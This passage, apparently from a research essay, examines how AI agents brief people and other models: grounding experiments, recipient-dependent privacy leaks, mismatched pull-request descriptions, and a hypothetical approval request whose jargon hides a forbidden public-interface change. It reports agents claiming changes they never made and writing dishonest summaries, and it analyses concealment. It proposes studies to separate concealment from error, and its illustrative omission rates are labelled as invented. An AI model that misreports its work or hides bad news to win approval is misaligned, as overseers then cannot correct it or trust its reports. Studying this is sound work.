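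Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes this pattern. After many tool calls, the model can produce text that is hard to follow, with chains of arrows, deep technical detail and references to thinking the user never saw. The guide suggests instructing the model to write its final message for someone who saw none of the work. The suggested instruction includes the line "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs." The guide gives no estimate of how often the problem occurs.

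Fable 5.1 has a different weakness. According to Anthropic, it uses little unexplained jargon but writes fewer updates, and its final message sometimes covers only the last step of the job. It may also run a command to show the user output that the product hides. It treats this output like Clark and Marshall's candle on the table, which both people can see, although only the model can see the output. Anthropic recommends telling the model this after each such command. Similarly, the models Ackerman tested did much better with an explicit list of who knew what.

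### Guiding a person and guiding another model

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model with human and AI partners. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to pick them out from a larger set and put them in the same order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets in a new order, typing as many messages as they liked. Baskets have no obvious individual names, so the partners had to work out their own. The model was GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off to keep its replies quick.

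| Director → matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person → person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| Model → model | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| Model → person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person → model | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (no clear trend) |

If pairs in which a model directed a person fell by a steady 15.3 points per round, they would drop from 85 percent to about 39 percent by round 4. Pairs of people passed 90 percent by then and used fewer words each round, with one pair eventually calling a basket the "scary rodent".

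The model's descriptions of a basket also became less consistent from round to round when its partner was a person. With another model as matcher, at least 60 percent of the content words in each description came from the previous round's description. With a person, this overlap started at about the level of human pairs but dropped sharply in rounds 3 and 4. The matchers' replies may have contributed, though nobody tested this. Model matchers usually repeated the whole description back, which could have helped the director stick to it, while people just typed something like "got it".

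Some people asked the model to clarify a description but gave up when its answers didn't help. They rated how much the collaboration improved over time at 2.12 out of 5. Being able to ask questions therefore protects a person only if the answers are useful. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) reports that Poelitz and colleagues found similar trouble in a puzzle task with GPT-4.1. The model sometimes failed to clarify when asked, or kept an assumption after its partner had corrected it. People also adopted the model's terms more often than it adopted theirs, so an overseer may start using an agent's own term without being sure what it means.

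The collapse in accuracy was only partly a failure to consider the reader. After round 1, the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would confuse any partner. It also had the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, which a person could remember. It could read that it had mentioned a "tall cylinder" but couldn't see which basket that was.

Zeng, Paige and colleagues kept the earlier pictures in context and ran 40 sessions between copies of the same model. Average accuracy stayed high, though a few sessions did worse. The follow-up also corrected the software and changed how the matcher saw its own choices, so the improvement may not be due to the pictures alone. It had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether a model with the pictures would still do badly with a human partner.

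The models were wordy even when they were accurate. When told to be concise but informative, GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710. When told to use one- or two-word descriptions in later rounds, they used 63 and 76 percent fewer words, respectively, and GPT-5.5 still placed 97.5 percent of the baskets correctly in the last round. The models could be brief, but they didn't work out from the general instruction that a partner who had already matched a basket four times needed less description. The two prompts differed in other ways too, so the demand for short descriptions may not explain the whole drop.

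An instruction to be brief may not help a person, though. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, which both papers discuss, pairs of people and pairs of models improved over repeated rounds. Pairs of one person and one model did poorly, even when the prompt told the model to write more like a human and use shorter descriptions. Two copies of a model may find a clipped label obvious when a person doesn't. This suggests an orchestrator tested only on briefs for copies of itself could still write poor reports for people.

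### What models disclose to each audience

In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested whether models reveal more private data to an AI agent than to a person. They wrote 222 scenarios about health, finance, legal and company records. Each prompt contained invented personal data, rules on handling it and a request such as "Can you pull up what you have on this patient for me?" One sentence described the recipient as either a person using a secure portal or an automated agent in a larger system. The model answered in plain text or in JSON, a structured data format.

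The table shows how often a response leaked private data, across 3,464 responses from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

| Recipient | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

These rates are high because the researchers designed the scenarios to elicit leaks. In a less adversarial test, the rate was 12 percent. The difference between audiences was largest for health records, where the rate was 59 percent for people and 83 percent for agents. It almost disappeared when the messages were in JSON, so it depends on format as well as recipient.

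A further test suggests that the models may be responding to a technical setting rather than to whether the recipient is a person or an agent. In 100 scenarios, GPT-4o revealed an average of 4.2 private fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be chance. If the models are responding to the setting, they would reveal about as much to an engineer who oversees an agent as to another agent. The same kind of test found no significant effect for Llama, although Llama had shown the largest difference in the main experiment.

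El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that chat training is one cause. Human raters penalize a model for revealing personal data to a user, but models get no comparable training on messages between agents. The researchers also propose that certain attention heads, the parts of a network that control which earlier text influences the next word, limit disclosure mainly when the recipient is human. Switching off one such head made a small Llama model reveal a Social Security number to a person. The researchers describe this result as preliminary, and they don't expect a strong effect in that model.

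This experiment shows that changing one sentence about the reader can change what a model includes. But the model should have withheld the facts in question from both audiences, so the experiment measures caution rather than judgment of what a reader needs. It suggests that orchestrators may share too much about customers with subagents. It is untested whether models' extra caution toward people also makes them withhold things an overseer needs to know.

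### Reports that don't match the work

Coding agents have written many public reports to people. To propose a change to a project, an agent opens a pull request, which contains the new code and a description for the reviewer. The reviewer can merge the change or reject it.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Their program scored whether each description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether it matched the type of task. The program flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7 percent, as badly mismatched. The researchers checked it against their own reading of 600 cases and found that it caught 55 percent of the mismatches and that about a quarter of its flags were false alarms.

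GitHub Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406. Its rate was 8.7 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for the other four agents combined. The researchers also sorted 432 partly or badly mismatched descriptions by type. Of these, 45 percent claimed changes the agent hadn't made, 22 percent left out significant changes, and 19 percent were placeholders or incomplete.

Only the omissions closely resemble under-informing. A claim about a change that doesn't exist is false whatever the reader knows. Some of these claims may come from agents that described the work before doing it and then stalled, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

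Reviewers merged 28 percent of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80 percent of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, whose mismatched pull requests were almost never merged. Without Copilot, the figures are about 62 and 82 percent. Merged pull requests took an average of 56 hours if they were mismatched and 16 if they weren't, a difference Gong and colleagues describe as wasted review effort. But mismatched pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, so the extra time may have been mostly waiting. The data also can't show whether reviewers noticed the mismatch in the 115 mismatched pull requests they merged.

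Agents may be no worse than people at describing code changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used two language models trained on code to measure how closely descriptions resembled the changes. Agents' descriptions scored 0.94 and 0.83 on average, and people's scored 0.93 and 0.78. However, a description could score well by restating the code, which the reviewer can already see. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises developers to train agents to explain the intent and scope of a whole change and the reasons for it, instead of stringing together the short notes saved with each step. Those notes record the agent's work, but a reviewer who didn't see that work needs it explained.

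Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also describes a test of honest reporting, in which models had to summarize a coding session where tests failed and some features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8.

That is a large improvement, but an honest summary can still be unclear, as Anthropic's advice about Fable 5's shorthand shows. Honesty toward people also doesn't guarantee complete briefs. Opus 4.8 had the lowest of these three rates, but its briefs in *AppSci-Bench* sometimes left out the attachment's field name.

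### An approval request that hides the decision

Suppose the agent working on the log-out bug finds that two requests sometimes renew the same login token at once, which ends the user's session. Its simplest repair changes a public function. To keep other programs working, the agent writes some code that still accepts calls in the old form, and in its notes it calls this code "the bridge". It then finds that the repair is simpler without the bridge. After two hours, it asks the user:

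"Cause confirmed: renewal race → stale token. The fix is ready and all tests pass with the bridge off. OK to ship with the bridge off?"

The user has to decide whether to break other programs that use the public interface, which they had forbidden, but they can't tell this from the message. "The bridge" could mean a debugging aid or a temporary setting, and everything else in the message favors saying yes. If they say yes, the agent can treat the answer as permission to change the interface, even though the user never knowingly gave it.

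A busy user may not think to ask what the bridge is, because "bridge" is an ordinary word and they may overrate how well they understand it, as the Italian speakers did with Spanish.

A better request would drop the label:

"May I change a public function, even though you told me not to? Changing it is the simplest way to stop users from losing their sessions, but other programs that call the function will break until someone updates them. I can also keep the old form working, which means more code to maintain. The tests pass either way, but they don't cover programs outside this project."

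This version is more than twice as long, and the added words give the user what they need to decide. It leaves out how two requests can renew the same token, because that wouldn't affect the answer. It also includes the limits of the tests. In the first version, "all tests pass" sounds like evidence that the change is safe, although the tests couldn't have detected the damage.

Anthropic's instructions for Fable 5 would help with this request, because they tell the model to give the outcome first, then the one or two things it needs from the user, "each explained as if new". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* adds a rule that agents whose work other people rely on should state plainly when they skipped a required check. That rule would apply here if the user had asked the agent to test the other programs.

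The undefined label might do less harm in a brief to a subagent than in a message to the user. A subagent told to "turn the bridge off" could search the code for "bridge", find out what it does, and perhaps notice that other programs depend on it. The user is less likely to look, and their approval may be the last check before the change goes live.

### Misjudging the reader, concealment and error

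The agent could have written the bad request for several reasons.

| Explanation | What the agent believes | What should improve the request |
|---|---|---|
| Simple error | No other program uses the old form of the function | Correct information |
| Misjudging the reader | Other programs will break, and the user will understand this from "the bridge" | A reminder of what the user has and hasn't seen |
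| Concealment | Other programs will break, and the user would refuse if they knew | Removing the advantage of getting a yes |

Simple error is the easiest to test for. The agent may never have learned that other programs call the function, since subagents sometimes fail to report problems, so an investigator can first check whether its context showed this. The investigator can then ask a copy of the agent, made just before it wrote the request, what turning the bridge off would do. If the copy answers wrongly, the agent probably didn't understand the consequences. But if the copy answers correctly, the agent could have misjudged the reader or concealed the problem.

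To separate those two, researchers could vary whether the missing fact makes approval more or less likely. Someone who misjudges readers should leave out good and bad news at similar rates, provided that both are equally prominent in the record. Someone who conceals things should mainly leave out bad news. Researchers could also vary whether the prompt reminds the model that the user hasn't seen the work. These invented omission rates show the patterns to look for:

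| Missing fact | Misjudging the reader, no reminder → reminder | Concealment, no reminder → reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Makes approval less likely | 40% → 10% | 60% → 55% |
| Makes approval more likely | 40% → 10% | 20% → 5% |

Real results would probably be less clear-cut. A reminder about the user might reduce concealment too, by suggesting to the model that somebody is checking its honesty. Training could also teach a model to leave out bad news because raters preferred cheerful reports, without the model considering what a particular reader knows. This habit would produce the pattern in the last column without any plan to deceive. The model's written reasoning might help distinguish these explanations, for instance if the model wrote that the user would object and then decided not to mention the other programs, but the absence of such a note would prove little.

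Existing evidence shows that briefings to human overseers can be dishonest or unclear. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists isolated instances of "deception by omission" in its alignment evaluations. Fable 5's references to thinking the reader hasn't seen look more like misjudging the reader than deception, because they make good news as hard to follow as bad news.

Fabricated progress reports are harder to classify. Anthropic says that telling Fable 5 to check each claim against its tool results nearly eliminated these reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. This suggests that many came from carelessness rather than a settled aim to mislead, though the instruction might also improve the behavior of a model that did aim to mislead.

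The calibration test described earlier for briefs would also work with people. The agent could predict how the user will answer a question such as "What will happen to other programs if you say yes?" If the agent predicted a correct answer and the user got it wrong, the agent misjudged its reader. If it predicted that the user wouldn't know, yet sent the request unchanged, misjudgment could not explain why it left the information out. A concealing agent might lie about its prediction, so researchers would need to reward it for accurate predictions, whether or not the user approved the request.
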